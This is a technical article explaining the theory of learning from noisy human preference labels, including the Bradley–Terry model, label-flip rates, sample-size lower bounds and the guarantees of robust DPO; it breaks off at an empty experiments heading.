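# Noise assumptions in the theory of learning from human preferences, and whether guarantees survive unbounded label noise

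## Preference labels, noise and what a guarantee promises

Methods for learning from human preferences train machine-learning systems on people's choices instead of correct answers or numerical scores. An annotator sees two outputs and picks the better one, and training makes outputs like the chosen one more likely. Developers of language models rely on these methods because nobody can write a scoring rule for good advice or a good summary, but most people can compare two attempts. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

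Annotators misread, disagree and sometimes choose almost at random. Theorists have proved that certain training procedures reach a good result anyway, given enough data, but each of these theorems needs an assumption about how wrong the labels can be. Whether such a theorem holds under "unbounded noise" depends on which of at least four meanings the phrase has.

### How choices become data

A preference label records which of two items an annotator chose. In an early example, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), the items were short stretches of a software agent's behaviour. For language models, they are answers to the same prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected such labels for InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test and showed them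 between four and nine answers to each prompt. The contractors ranked the answers, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs, so four answers gave 6 pairs and nine gave 36. The resulting training data covered about 33,000 prompts.

Pairs from the same ranking are not independent. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the model overfitted after a single pass, so they kept the pairs from each prompt together. In the theory, n usually counts independent comparisons, and the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine answers provide less evidence than 36 independent comparisons would.

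The contractors who labeled the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) points out that choosing at random between two answers would produce 50% agreement. In that project, agreement ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%. Some disagreement is unavoidable. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that many comparisons have no unambiguous right answer, especially between similar outputs, and that labelers disagreed even when they understood the task alike and tried to be consistent. In the summarization project, low-confidence labels helped the model less than confident ones, but leaving them out made it worse.

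### The Bradley–Terry model

Theory needs a formula for how often people choose one answer over another. Most of the work on RLHF starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952. Each answer has a hidden number, its reward, that stands for how good it is. Write Δ for the reward of answer A minus the reward of answer B. The probability p that an annotator picks A is then

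p = σ(Δ/ω) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/ω)),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at zero. The noise scale ω sets how large a reward difference must be before choices become reliable. When Δ equals ω, annotators pick the better answer 73% of the time; when Δ is three times ω, 95%.

As a running example, suppose annotators comparing answers A and B choose A 80% of the time when the labels are clean, so p = 0.8. The formula then gives Δ/ω = ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Clean labels still include the one in five that goes to the worse answer, because p describes what annotators choose before anyone flips or tampers with a record. A p of 0.8 is plausible. Two annotators who choose independently at p = 0.8 agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and the 72.6% agreement at OpenAI would correspond to p of about 0.84 if every pair were equally hard,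 which real pairs are not.

Papers on language models mostly leave ω out. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) keeps it as an explicit parameter and assumes its value is known. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) mentions it in a footnote and sets it to 1. Leaving ω out matters little while the noise scale is fixed, since multiplying Δ and ω by the same number leaves p unchanged, but it obscures a good deal about what happens as the noise grows.

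### From labels to a reward model, or straight to a policy

RLHF has three phases in the account of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good example answers. They then fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. For each preference label the loss is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

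which is small when the reward model scores the chosen answer well above the rejected one. Suppose the data hold 1,000 labels for the running example, 800 of them for A. The loss is lowest when the fitted difference equals ln 4, because the predicted probability then matches the observed 80%. The 200 labels for B do not drop out of the calculation: they fix the size of the difference.

In the third phase, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model, called the policy, to produce answers with high reward. Training also applies a penalty of β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Without this penalty, the policy could drift towards unusual answers on which the reward model is inaccurate.

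Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues use the fact that the penalized objective has an exact solution,

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where x is the prompt, y an answer, π_ref the starting model and Z(x) the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

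r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is hard to compute because it sums over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the reward of B is subtracted from that of A. The remaining difference replaces Δ in the Bradley–Terry formula, and DPO trains the policy on the reward model's loss with β log[π/π_ref] in place of r. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likens the procedure to supervised learning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still trains the reward model on the same loss, which has no noise scale.

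In the DPO loss, β is a regularization strength that developers choose, and changing it does not change the labels. It can be mistaken for a noise parameter because it appears inside the logistic function, where a noise parameter might also appear. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) does use β for noise, and there it equals the inverse of ω.

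The annotators' noise scale and DPO's β interact. Suppose the true noise scale is 2, but DPO implicitly assumes the usual value of 1. With unlimited data and a flexible enough policy, the fitted reward differences are half their true size, and the trained policy is the same one that a developer who knew the noise scale would get by doubling β. Noisier choices therefore keep the trained policy closer to the model it started from.

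### The parts of a guarantee

A theorem by Zhu and colleagues has the standard form. They assume that each answer has d numerical features, which for a language model would come from its second-to-last layer, and that the reward is a weighted sum of those features with unknown weights. The learner receives n comparisons. The measure of success is the suboptimality gap, the expected reward of the best policy minus that of the learned policy. Leaving aside a technical regularization term, the theorem is that with probability at least 1 − δ,

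gap ≤ C · (1/γ) · √((d + log(1/δ))/n) · (coverage factor),

where C is a fixed constant.

An unlucky sample can make the bound fail, with probability at most δ. At δ = 0.05, this happens for at most one dataset in twenty. Since δ enters only through a logarithm, a smaller δ requires little extra data. Because of the square root, a hundred times as many comparisons make the bound ten times smaller. A model with more parameters needs more comparisons to reach the same bound.

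In this theorem, coverage means that the data contain enough comparisons in every direction relevant to the best policy. If annotators only compared answers that differ in length but not in accuracy, their labels would give no information about the weight on accuracy, however large n became. The coverage factor stays small when the comparisons span the features of the best policy's answers, and it grows without limit when they miss one of those features.

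The theorem assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with ω = 1. This noise assumption also enters through γ, the slope of the logistic curve at the largest reward that the theorem allows. If rewards can reach 1, the factor 1/γ is about 5; if they can reach 5, it is about 150. The factor grows because larger reward differences make labels more reliable, and near-certain labels show which answer wins but very little about by how much. Shah and colleagues prove that the worst-case error in estimating the rewards diverges if the rewards may be arbitrarily large.

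A guarantee also applies only to a particular algorithm. The bound above holds for a "pessimistic" procedure, which marks down answers that the data cover poorly. The plain procedure fits the most likely reward, then always gives the answer with the highest fitted reward. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible answers in which the plain procedure's expected gap stays at 0.1 or more for every n above 1, even though the labels follow the assumed noise model perfectly. So a failure to learn is not by itself evidence that the noise was too strong.

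A bound is vacuous if it is true but excludes nothing. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, so that no gap can exceed 2. If C and the coverage factor are 1 and d is 1,000, then 5,000 comparisons give a bound of about 2.3, which is vacuous. With 500,000 comparisons the bound is about 0.23, which excludes most of the possible range. Vacuity is a property of the bound and the sample size, so a policy with a vacuous bound may still be perfectly good, and more data or a sharper proof might show that.

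### What unlimited data would reveal

Identifiability is a harder limit. A quantity is identifiable when the distribution of the data determines it, so that unlimited data would reveal it. Skalse and colleagues observe that no amount of preference data can distinguish two reward functions that produce exactly the same preferences. In the running example with ω = 1, rewards of 1.39 for A and 0 for B give p = 0.8, and so do rewards of 101.39 and 100.

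This ambiguity is harmless because, as Rafailov and colleagues show, adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the preferences nor the best policy. Theorists usually remove it by convention. Shah and colleagues, for example, require the rewards to sum to zero. They also require the comparisons to link all the items, directly or through a chain of others. If nobody compared items in one group with items in another, the data would not show which group is better, and that ambiguity could change the decision.

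Noisy labels can even identify more than noiseless ones. An annotator who always picked A would show only that Δ is above zero, but one who picks A 80% of the time shows, over enough repetitions, that Δ is 1.39 times ω. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that noiseless comparisons reveal only an order, while Bradley–Terry choices also reveal sizes. They add that the result depends heavily on the precise structure of the noise. If the noise scale ω is unknown, the labels determine only the ratio Δ/ω.

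### Four meanings of "unbounded noise"

The effect on a guarantee depends on which quantity becomes unbounded, and a theorem that covers one of the four cases below may not cover another.

The flip rate ε is the probability that a random error, such as a slip of the mouse or a recording error, reverses a label after the annotator has chosen. At ε = 0.1, the share of labels for A in the running example drops from 80% to 74% (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) prove a guarantee for this kind of noise, assuming that the learner knows ε and that ε is below one half. At one half, each label is equally likely to be A or B. Noise is unbounded in this sense when ε can be one half or more.

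When the noise scale ω grows, annotators find the answers harder to tell apart, but nobody reverses a label. If ω becomes ten times larger while the rewards stay the same, the share for A falls from 80% to about 53%, and at a hundred times it is about 50.3%. The share stays above one half however large ω becomes, whereas flips can push it below. Here "unbounded" means that ω may grow without limit.

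Noise can also vary from pair to pair. In the running example, an annotator picks the worse answer with probability 0.2. For two answers of nearly equal reward, that probability might be 0.499, and for a closer pair 0.4999. Bounded noise, also known as Massart noise, is the assumption that this probability stays below one half by at least some fixed margin for every pair. Ordinary Bradley–Terry labels violate this assumption whenever two answers can be arbitrarily close in reward, even with ω = 1 and no flips. Noise can therefore be unbounded in this third sense while most labels are quite reliable.

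In the last case, an adversary may change a share α of the data, called the corruption fraction, in any way it likes. Suppose the running example has 1,000 labels, 800 of them for A. Random flips at ε = 0.1 would reverse about 80 labels for A and 20 for B, leaving 740 for A. An adversary with α = 0.1 can reverse 100 labels for A, leaving 700. In a larger dataset, it could target a single kind of prompt and might reverse the majority there while the overall share of bad labels stayed low. Unbounded noise in this sense is corruption with no cap on α.

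Authors do not agree on letters, and some of the clashes fall on exactly the quantities that need keeping apart.

| Symbol | Meaning | Other usage |
|---|---|---|
| p | clean probability of choosing A over B | |
| Δ | reward of A minus reward of B | target for the suboptimality gap in Chowdhury and colleagues |
| ω | noise scale | σ in Shah and colleagues and in the footnote by Zhu and colleagues |
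| ε | flip rate | |
| α | corruption fraction | |
| β | regularization strength in DPO | inverse noise scale in Skalse and colleagues |

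## Why labels no better than coin flips carry no information

Random flipping is the easiest of the four kinds of noise to analyse, because a single number, the flip rate ε, describes it. At ε = 1/2 the labels carry no information about the reward, and just below 1/2 a learner needs enormous amounts of data.

### From clean choices to recorded labels

The record of a comparison can show A for two reasons. Either the annotator chose A and no flip followed, which has probability (1 − ε)p, or the annotator chose B and a flip reversed the label, which has probability ε(1 − p). Adding the two gives the observed choice probability,

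q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

Chowdhury and colleagues start from this formula in their work on robust DPO, and the textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* derives it for classification with ordinary yes-or-no labels. In the running example, where annotators choose A 80% of the time, a flip rate of 0.3 gives q = 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

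q − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2).

Flips therefore multiply the difference between each choice probability and one half by the same factor, 1 − 2ε. At ε = 0.3 the factor is 0.4, so A's lead over an even split shrinks from 30 percentage points to 12.

The factor 1 − 2ε can be read as the share of labels that the noise leaves untouched. Flipping labels at rate ε is equivalent to replacing a random share 2ε of them with fair coin tosses, because half of the tosses match the original label by chance. For example, replacing 60% of the labels with coin tosses reverses 30% of them on average, just as flips at ε = 0.3 do. A phrase such as "50% label noise" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean that coin tosses replaced half of the labels, in which case ε is 0.25 and a learner can still recover the preference, or that half of the labels are reversed, in which case ε is 0.5 and the labels carry no information.

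### A flip rate of exactly one half

When ε = 1/2, the factor 1 − 2ε is zero, so q equals 1/2 for every p. The recorded labels would split evenly whether the annotators all preferred A or all preferred B.

No algorithm can distinguish two rewards that give datasets with the same distribution. Its output depends only on the dataset and perhaps some random numbers of its own, so the output also has the same distribution under both rewards. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2015) uses this reasoning, which goes back to the statistician Lucien Le Cam, to show that no learner can avoid some error when two hypotheses produce data with the same distribution and no single action is best under both.

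In the running example, A's reward exceeds B's by 1.39. Suppose instead that B's reward could exceed A's by 1.39, and let s be the probability that the algorithm chooses A. Its expected suboptimality gap is 1.39 × (1 − s) if A is better and 1.39 × s if B is better. The two gaps sum to 1.39 for every s, so at least one of them is 0.69 or more, which is the gap from ignoring the labels and tossing a coin. This holds for any number of labels n. According to the textbook chapter, learning at a noise rate of one half is impossible in any amount of computation time.

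A language model trained on such a dataset may still improve by learning from the text of the prompts and answers, but it cannot learn anything from the preference labels. The result requires a flip rate of one half for every label. If coin tosses replaced 90% of the labels and the other 10% stayed intact, ε would be 0.45, and enough data would still show which answer annotators prefer.

### Why the rate must lie below one half

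When the flip rate ε is known, labels are useless only if ε is exactly one half. A learner who knows that ε = 0.7 can reverse every label and proceed with ε = 0.3. If a programming error exchanges the columns for chosen and rejected answers, then ε = 1, and a developer who knows about the error can recover the clean data by reversing every label.

The difficulty arises when the learner does not know on which side of one half the rate lies. Take any reward function r with flip rate ε, and compare it with the reversed reward −r and flip rate 1 − ε. Because σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), reversing the reward turns each p into 1 − p. The observed probability under the second description is

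(1 − ε) + (1 − 2(1 − ε))(1 − p) = (1 − ε) − (1 − 2ε)(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p,

which is the original q. In the running example, a 62% share for A fits annotators who choose A 80% of the time with 30% of labels flipped. It fits equally well with annotators who choose A 20% of the time with 70% of labels flipped (0.7 + (−0.4) × 0.2 = 0.62). The match holds for every pair at once, so comparing more answers does not help, and neither does unlimited data. Yet the best answer under r is the worst under −r.

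Without the condition ε < 1/2, nothing in the model connects "annotators' labels favour A" with "A is better". The condition is therefore more than a technical device for keeping 1 − 2ε positive in a theorem's denominator.

Angluin and Laird (1988) gave this explanation in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, when they introduced random label flips into the theory of classification. They studied a learner who must identify an unknown set from examples labeled as members or non-members. They point out that when the error rate ε is above one half, the labels are just as informative about the complement of the set, with the smaller error rate 1 − ε. But they add that a learner who knows the complement is not among the candidate sets might recognize that the labels are mostly wrong.

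Constraints on reward models rarely rule out the sign-reversed reward. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023) requires the reward weights to sum to zero and to have limited length, and both conditions still hold if the sign of every weight is reversed. Outside knowledge can still show whether the noise rate is above or below one half. For example, if the dataset includes comparisons between a sensible answer and a string of random characters, the labels on those pairs reveal this, provided that the rate is the same on all pairs.

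### The cost of approaching one half

For any fixed ε below one half, enough labels reveal which answer annotators prefer. The question is how many "enough" is.

Begin with a pair that has a definite right answer, so that every annotator would choose it and only flips cause errors. A learner collects n independent labels and takes the majority. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, limits the probability of a wrong majority to exp(−n(1 − 2ε)²/2). Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives

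n = 2 ln(20)/(1 − 2ε)² ≈ 6/(1 − 2ε)².

Where annotators themselves disagree, the lead is smaller and the number rises. For the running example the same calculation gives about 16.6/(1 − 2ε)².

| Flip rate ε | Observed share for A, running example | Labels for 95% confidence, definite answer | Labels for 95% confidence, running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 6 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 74% | 10 | 26 |
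| 0.3 | 62% | 38 | 104 |
| 0.4 | 56% | 150 | 416 |
| 0.49 | 50.6% | 15,000 | 42,000 |
| 0.499 | 50.06% | 1.5 million | 4.2 million |
| 0.5 | 50% | no number suffices | no number suffices |

These numbers are sufficient but not always necessary. With no flips and a definite answer, one label would be enough. Not every pair in a preference dataset needs this many labels of its own, because a reward model pools evidence from different pairs that share features. The labels must be independent, since asking one annotator 150 times would mostly repeat the same mistake.

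Perhaps a cleverer method than majority voting could do with far fewer labels. A comparison of two candidate rewards rules this out. Under one candidate, annotators always choose A, and under the other they always choose B. After flips, the share of labels for A is 1 − ε or ε. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between these two distributions measures how well one label separates the candidates. It equals

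(1 − 2ε) · ln((1 − ε)/ε).

When ε is near one half, the logarithm is approximately 2(1 − 2ε), so the whole expression is approximately 2(1 − 2ε)². The factor 1 − 2ε appears twice because noise has two effects. It reduces the margin by which labels favour the true candidate to 1 − 2ε, and it makes each label weaker evidence, since a label for A is only slightly more likely under one candidate than under the other.

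With n independent labels, the divergence is n times as large. Pinsker's inequality converts it into a limit on the total variation distance, the greatest difference between the probabilities of any event under the two candidates. Near one half, this distance is at most about (1 − 2ε)√n. Le Cam's argument then gives the lower bound: under one of the candidates, any method picks the wrong answer with probability at least

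(1 − (1 − 2ε)√n)/2.

To bring the error down to 5%, a method needs (1 − 2ε)√n to be at least 0.9, so it needs at least 0.81/(1 − 2ε)² labels. At ε = 0.49 this lower bound is about 2,000 labels, while the upper bound from Hoeffding's inequality is 15,000. The true requirement is roughly 6,800. Better proofs could narrow the range, but both bounds grow as 1/(1 − 2ε)², so the number of labels any method needs grows at least that fast.

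The same factor applies to any two rewards, including ones that differ only slightly. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (2015) explains more generally how passing data through a noisy channel brings probability distributions strictly closer together. *Application of information-percolation method to reconstruction problems on graphs* (2018) gives a formula for the size of this contraction in symmetric channels with two inputs, which for random flips is (1 − 2ε)². A label therefore retains at most 16% of its power to separate two rewards at ε = 0.3, 4% at 0.4, and 0.04% at 0.49.

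Flipping labels at rate ε is equivalent to replacing a share 2ε of them with coin tosses and leaving the rest untouched. If the learner knew which labels were coin tosses, it could discard them and keep (1 − 2ε)n good ones, and the data requirement would grow only as 1/(1 − 2ε). It grows as the square of that because the learner doesn't know which labels are good. Van Rooyen and Williamson prove a lower bound for corrupted data in general, and for random flips it contains 1 − 2ε without the square. That bound is correct, but it greatly understates how much data is needed when ε is near one half.

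Real reward models have many weights to estimate. For Bradley–Terry labels and a reward that is a weighted sum of d features, Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan prove a lower bound that covers random flips. Their subject is privacy: each annotator's label goes through a random flip before the learner sees it, so that nobody can be sure what the annotator chose. They measure privacy by a budget, which they write as ε; call it b here, to keep it apart from the flip rate. A budget of b corresponds to a flip rate of 1/(1 + e^b), and a small budget means strong privacy and many flips. When n is large enough, the expected squared error of any estimator is at least a constant times

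d/n + d/((e^b − 1)²n).

The error measure here gives the most weight to directions that the comparisons cover well. For a flip rate of ε, e^b − 1 equals (1 − 2ε)/ε, so the additional term is ε²/(1 − 2ε)² times the clean one, or 4 times at ε = 0.4 and about 600 times at ε = 0.49. The requirement therefore grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)² for whole reward functions as well as for single pairs, and the upper bound for robust DPO has the matching dependence on ε.

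Angluin and Laird found the same shrinking margin by counting how often a rule disagrees with the labels. Suppose one rule picks the right answer on every pair and another is wrong on 10% of them. At a flip rate of 0.4, the correct rule disagrees with 40% of the labels and the faulty one with 42%. At 0.49, they disagree with 49% and 49.2%, so the gap falls from 2 percentage points to 0.2. A learner must estimate the disagreement rates precisely enough to detect this gap.

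A larger noise scale ω also makes preferences harder to detect, even without flips. When Δ/ω is small, p exceeds one half by about Δ/(4ω), so the number of labels needed grows as ω². In the running example, multiplying ω by ten raises the number of labels needed from 17 to about 1,250.

Because of these lower bounds, a useful guarantee can hold for every flip probability ε below one half only if its sample size depends on ε. With a million labels and ε = 0.49995, for example, every method picks the wrong answer at least 45% of the time under one of the two candidate rewards.

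### Reward size and noise

Flipping labels with probability below one half preserves the direction of a preference but obscures its size. Even without flips, Bradley–Terry labels determine only the ratio Δ/ω.

An unknown flip rate adds a second ambiguity. For small differences, the logistic curve is almost a straight line with slope 1/4, which gives

q ≈ 1/2 + (1 − 2ε) · Δ/(4ω).

We can then estimate little more than the product (1 − 2ε)Δ/ω from the labels. With ω = 1, a reward difference of 0.4 and a flip rate of 0.25 give q = 0.5493, while a difference of 0.2 with no flips gives q = 0.5498. Telling these two cases apart with 95% confidence would take about 11 million labels of a single pair. But a difference very slightly below 0.2 with no flips would give exactly the same q as the first case, because one observed share cannot determine both the reward difference and the flip rate.

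The ambiguity is less severe when some reward differences are large. With ε = 0.25, the expected share of labels favoring the better answer cannot exceed 75%, whereas without flips it approaches 100% as Δ grows. About 80 labels would usually distinguish a difference of 4 with ε = 0.25, which gives 74%, from a difference of 2 without flips, which gives 88%. An unknown flip rate is therefore much harder to estimate from a dataset of close comparisons than from one that includes easy comparisons.

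The flip rate is easier to estimate in classification than in preference data. Angluin and Laird assume that every example has one correct label, so the best rule disagrees with the labels at exactly the flip rate. They can estimate that rate knowing only that it is below one half. In preference data, annotators disagree even when no labels are flipped. If 38% of the labels favor B, it may be that 38% of annotators prefer B, or that only 20% do and a flip rate of 0.3 raised the share to 38%.

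A learner who ignores flips will underestimate reward differences. In the running example with ε = 0.3, fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the observed 62% gives a difference of 0.49 instead of 1.39. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan prove that flips always shrink the log-odds of the more popular answer, to at most 1 − ε times their clean value. A uniform flip rate preserves the ranking of answers, but the smaller fitted differences keep the trained policy closer to its starting model. If labels are noisier for one kind of prompt than for another, training will also respond more weakly to preferences on the noisier kind.

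### Flips that depend on the label

So far, the flip rate has been the same whichever answer the annotator chose. Suppose instead that A is always on the left of the screen and that a faulty form sometimes records "left" when the annotator clicked on the right. Write ε_A for the probability that a choice of A becomes a label for B, and ε_B for the probability that a choice of B becomes a label for A. The observed probability is

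q = (1 − ε_A)p + ε_B(1 − p) = ε_B + (1 − ε_A − ε_B)p.

The quantity 1 − ε_A − ε_B replaces 1 − 2ε, and the condition ε < 1/2 becomes ε_A + ε_B < 1. If the two rates sum to exactly one, q equals ε_B whatever annotators prefer. With ε_A = 0.2 and ε_B = 0.8, 80% of the labels go to A on every pair, as if each label were decided by flipping a biased coin. The dataset contains no information about the reward, even though it appears to show a strong preference. If the sum exceeds one, a stronger preference for A produces fewer labels for A.

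One of the rates may exceed one half if the other is small enough. With ε_A = 0.6 and ε_B = 0.1, A receives only 34% of the labels in the running example, although annotators prefer it. With no preference, A would receive 25%, so 34% is still evidence in A's favour, but a learner needs the two rates to interpret it. Assigning the positions at random is a simple precaution. The flips then affect each answer like uniform flips at the average rate of 0.35, and the preferred answer receives 59% of the labels. The average rate is below one half exactly when the two rates sum to less than one.

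*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) analyses flips of this kind in classification, and credits Angluin and Laird with the version that has a single rate below one half. It assumes that the two flip rates sum to less than one and that the learner knows both. Its method corrects the training loss so that the average over the flips equals the loss on clean labels. The correction divides by one minus the sum of the rates, so it fails when the sum is one. Van Rooyen and Williamson show that a learner that knows the rates can in principle undo the flips, on average, whenever the sum differs from one, even if it is above one.

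In *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013) drop the assumption that the learner knows the rates. Their motivating problem is telling neutrons from gamma rays in a detector when physicists cannot obtain pure samples of either. They work with the share of wrong labels within each recorded class instead of the probability of a flip, but Bayes' rule converts one into the other, and the two shares sum to less than one exactly when the two flip probabilities do. They point out that without this condition, swapping the two classes and replacing each share with its complement explains the data equally well. This is the same reversal as between r and −r, with two rates in place of one. They trace the condition to a 1998 paper by Blum and Mitchell and describe it as requiring, in a certain sense, that a majority of labels be correct on average.

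That kind of average is enough only if the flip rates do not also vary between comparisons. Angluin and Laird give an example with two items that both belong to the set the learner is looking for. One item makes up 10% of the examples and has a flip rate of 0.6, and the other makes up 90% and has a flip rate of 0.48. The average flip rate is 0.492, which is below one half, so the correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. But a rule that wrongly excludes the rarer item disagrees with only 47.2%. A learner who picks the rule with the fewest disagreements will therefore choose the wrong one more reliably as the data grow. In preference data, a flip rate above one half on one kind of prompt can likewise reverse what a model learns about those prompts, even when most labels in the dataset are correct.

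## Guarantees when labels are flipped at random at a fixed rate

At any flip rate ε below one half, the labels still show which answers annotators prefer, but the amount of data needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)². Chowdhury and colleagues change the DPO loss to cancel the effect of the flips on average, and they prove that the trained policy approaches the one that unlimited clean labels would give. Im and Li (2026), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove that ordinary DPO and two similar methods can order new pairs correctly with no change to the loss.

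### The robust DPO loss

The method by Chowdhury and colleagues, robust DPO or rDPO, uses a known flip rate ε below one half and computes the ordinary DPO loss twice for each label. L(observed) treats the recorded label as correct, and L(reversed) treats the opposite label as correct. The corrected loss is

[(1 − ε) · L(observed) − ε · L(reversed)] / (1 − 2ε).

The proof that this loss is unbiased takes a few lines. Suppose the annotator chose A, and write L_A and L_B for the DPO loss on a label for A and on a label for B. With probability 1 − ε the record shows A, and the corrected loss is [(1 − ε)L_A − εL_B]/(1 − 2ε). With probability ε it shows B, and the corrected loss is [(1 − ε)L_B − εL_A]/(1 − 2ε). In the average, the L_B terms cancel and leave

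[(1 − ε)² − ε²] · L_A / (1 − 2ε) = L_A,

because (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε. Averaged over the flips, the corrected loss on noisy labels therefore equals the ordinary loss on clean ones. The argument uses nothing specific to DPO, so the same correction works for training a reward model or for other losses on pairs.

At the true reward difference in the running example, 1.39, L_A is 0.22 and L_B is 1.61. With ε = 0.3, the corrected loss is −0.82 for a label for A and 2.65 for a label for B. The negative loss has no meaning by itself, because only the average over the random flips matters. If the annotator chose A, that average is 0.7 × (−0.82) + 0.3 × 2.65 = 0.22, which equals L_A.

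If a share s of the labels on a pair favours A, minimizing the corrected loss is the same as minimizing the ordinary loss with a share of (s − ε)/(1 − 2ε). At ε = 0.3, an observed share of 62% becomes 80%, the correct share before flipping. But small samples can produce impossible shares. If 8 of 10 labels favour A, the corrected share is 125%, and the loss has no minimum because it keeps falling as the fitted reward difference grows. Preference datasets often hold a single label per pair, so the preferred response has an observed share of 100% and a corrected share of 175%. Robust DPO therefore depends on different pairs sharing parameters, so that their errors average out, and on a limit to the size of the parameters.

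The gradient of ordinary DPO pushes the policy towards each recorded label with a strength of one minus the probability the policy already gives that label. Robust DPO adds a constant ε/(1 − 2ε) to this strength, which is 0.75 at ε = 0.3, so the strength never falls to zero. As Chowdhury and colleagues point out, robust DPO also pushes harder towards the wrong labels, and it succeeds because the correct labels outnumber them.

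### Two other losses for known flip rates

The conservative loss, or cDPO, comes from a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell. It averages the two terms:

(1 − ε) · L(observed) + ε · L(reversed).

The conservative and rDPO formulas differ by a sign and a denominator and are easy to confuse. For example, *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) prints the conservative formula under the name rDPO.

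The two losses have opposite effects. The conservative loss (cDPO) replaces an observed share s with ε + (1 − 2ε)s, which is equivalent to flipping the labels a second time. In the running example at ε = 0.3, this reduces A's observed share from 62% to about 55% and gives a fitted reward difference of 0.19, compared with 0.49 for ordinary DPO and a true value of 1.39. Unlimited data would not remove this bias. However, cDPO does protect against overconfidence, because it stops pushing the policy towards a label once the policy gives that label a probability of 1 − ε.

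The conservative loss is also a rough substitute for a third loss, the exact likelihood of the noisy labels. If m is the fitted reward difference in favour of the recorded choice, this loss is

−log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)].

Chowdhury and colleagues set the likelihood loss aside as biased, because its average over the flips differs from the clean DPO loss. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, derive the same loss by another route, apart from a constant that does not affect training, and call it unbiased, using the word in a different sense. With unlimited data and a flexible policy, the likelihood loss is lowest at the clean probability, 80% in the running example, although its value there differs from that of the clean loss. Unlike the robust DPO loss, it has a lower bound, and it moves the policy very little towards labels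 that the policy strongly contradicts.

### What the robust DPO bound needs

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the suboptimality gap of the robust DPO policy is at most of order

r_max · √κ/(β · slope) · √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε).

Here r_max is the largest possible reward, κ measures coverage, and slope is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the allowed range. β, d and n are defined as before.

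The factor 1 − 2ε enters through the curvature of the loss. Dividing the loss by 1 − 2ε does not move its minimum, so the division can be left out here. Random variation in the labels then changes the gradient of the loss by an amount of order √(d/n), whatever the flip rate. Flips reduce the curvature by the factor 1 − 2ε, so the same change in gradient moves the minimum 1/(1 − 2ε) times as far. The rest of the proof converts this error in the parameters into a gap in reward. For a given gap, robust DPO needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as DPO with clean labels. As ε approaches one half, the lower bound for any method grows at the same rate, so no other method can improve on this dependence by more than a constant factor.

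The bound also requires that clean labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the learner can reach the policy that is optimal for the true reward. "Optimal" here means best after the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the theorem compares the trained policy with this optimum rather than with the highest reward available.

The policies must be log-linear, meaning that the log-probability of an answer is a weighted sum of fixed features plus a constant that depends on the prompt. For a language model, this means training only the last layer. The parameter bound also covers neural networks whose features change during training, but it then has an extra term that increases with ε and does not shrink as n grows.

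As in the theorem by Zhu and colleagues, parameters and features must be bounded to keep the slope above zero. If β times the largest allowed score is 0.1, the factor 1/slope is about 4; if that product is 1, the factor is about 57.

Finally, the starting model must produce answers that vary in every feature direction. The number κ compares the features' variation under the trained policy with their variation under the starting model in its worst-covered direction. If the sampled comparisons leave a direction out, the bound gains a term of order √κ · (d/n)^(1/4). This term shrinks only about threefold when the amount of data grows a hundredfold.

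Chowdhury and colleagues argue that κ can be as small as order d, in which case the bound scales as d/√n. Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, has 4,096 features in its last layer, so even with no flips and every other factor set to 1, the bound falls below 1 only when n exceeds about 16.8 million. With 20,000 comparisons, it is vacuous. The bound shows how the error scales with noise and data, but it cannot be used to certify any particular language model.

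### Experiments with robust DPO

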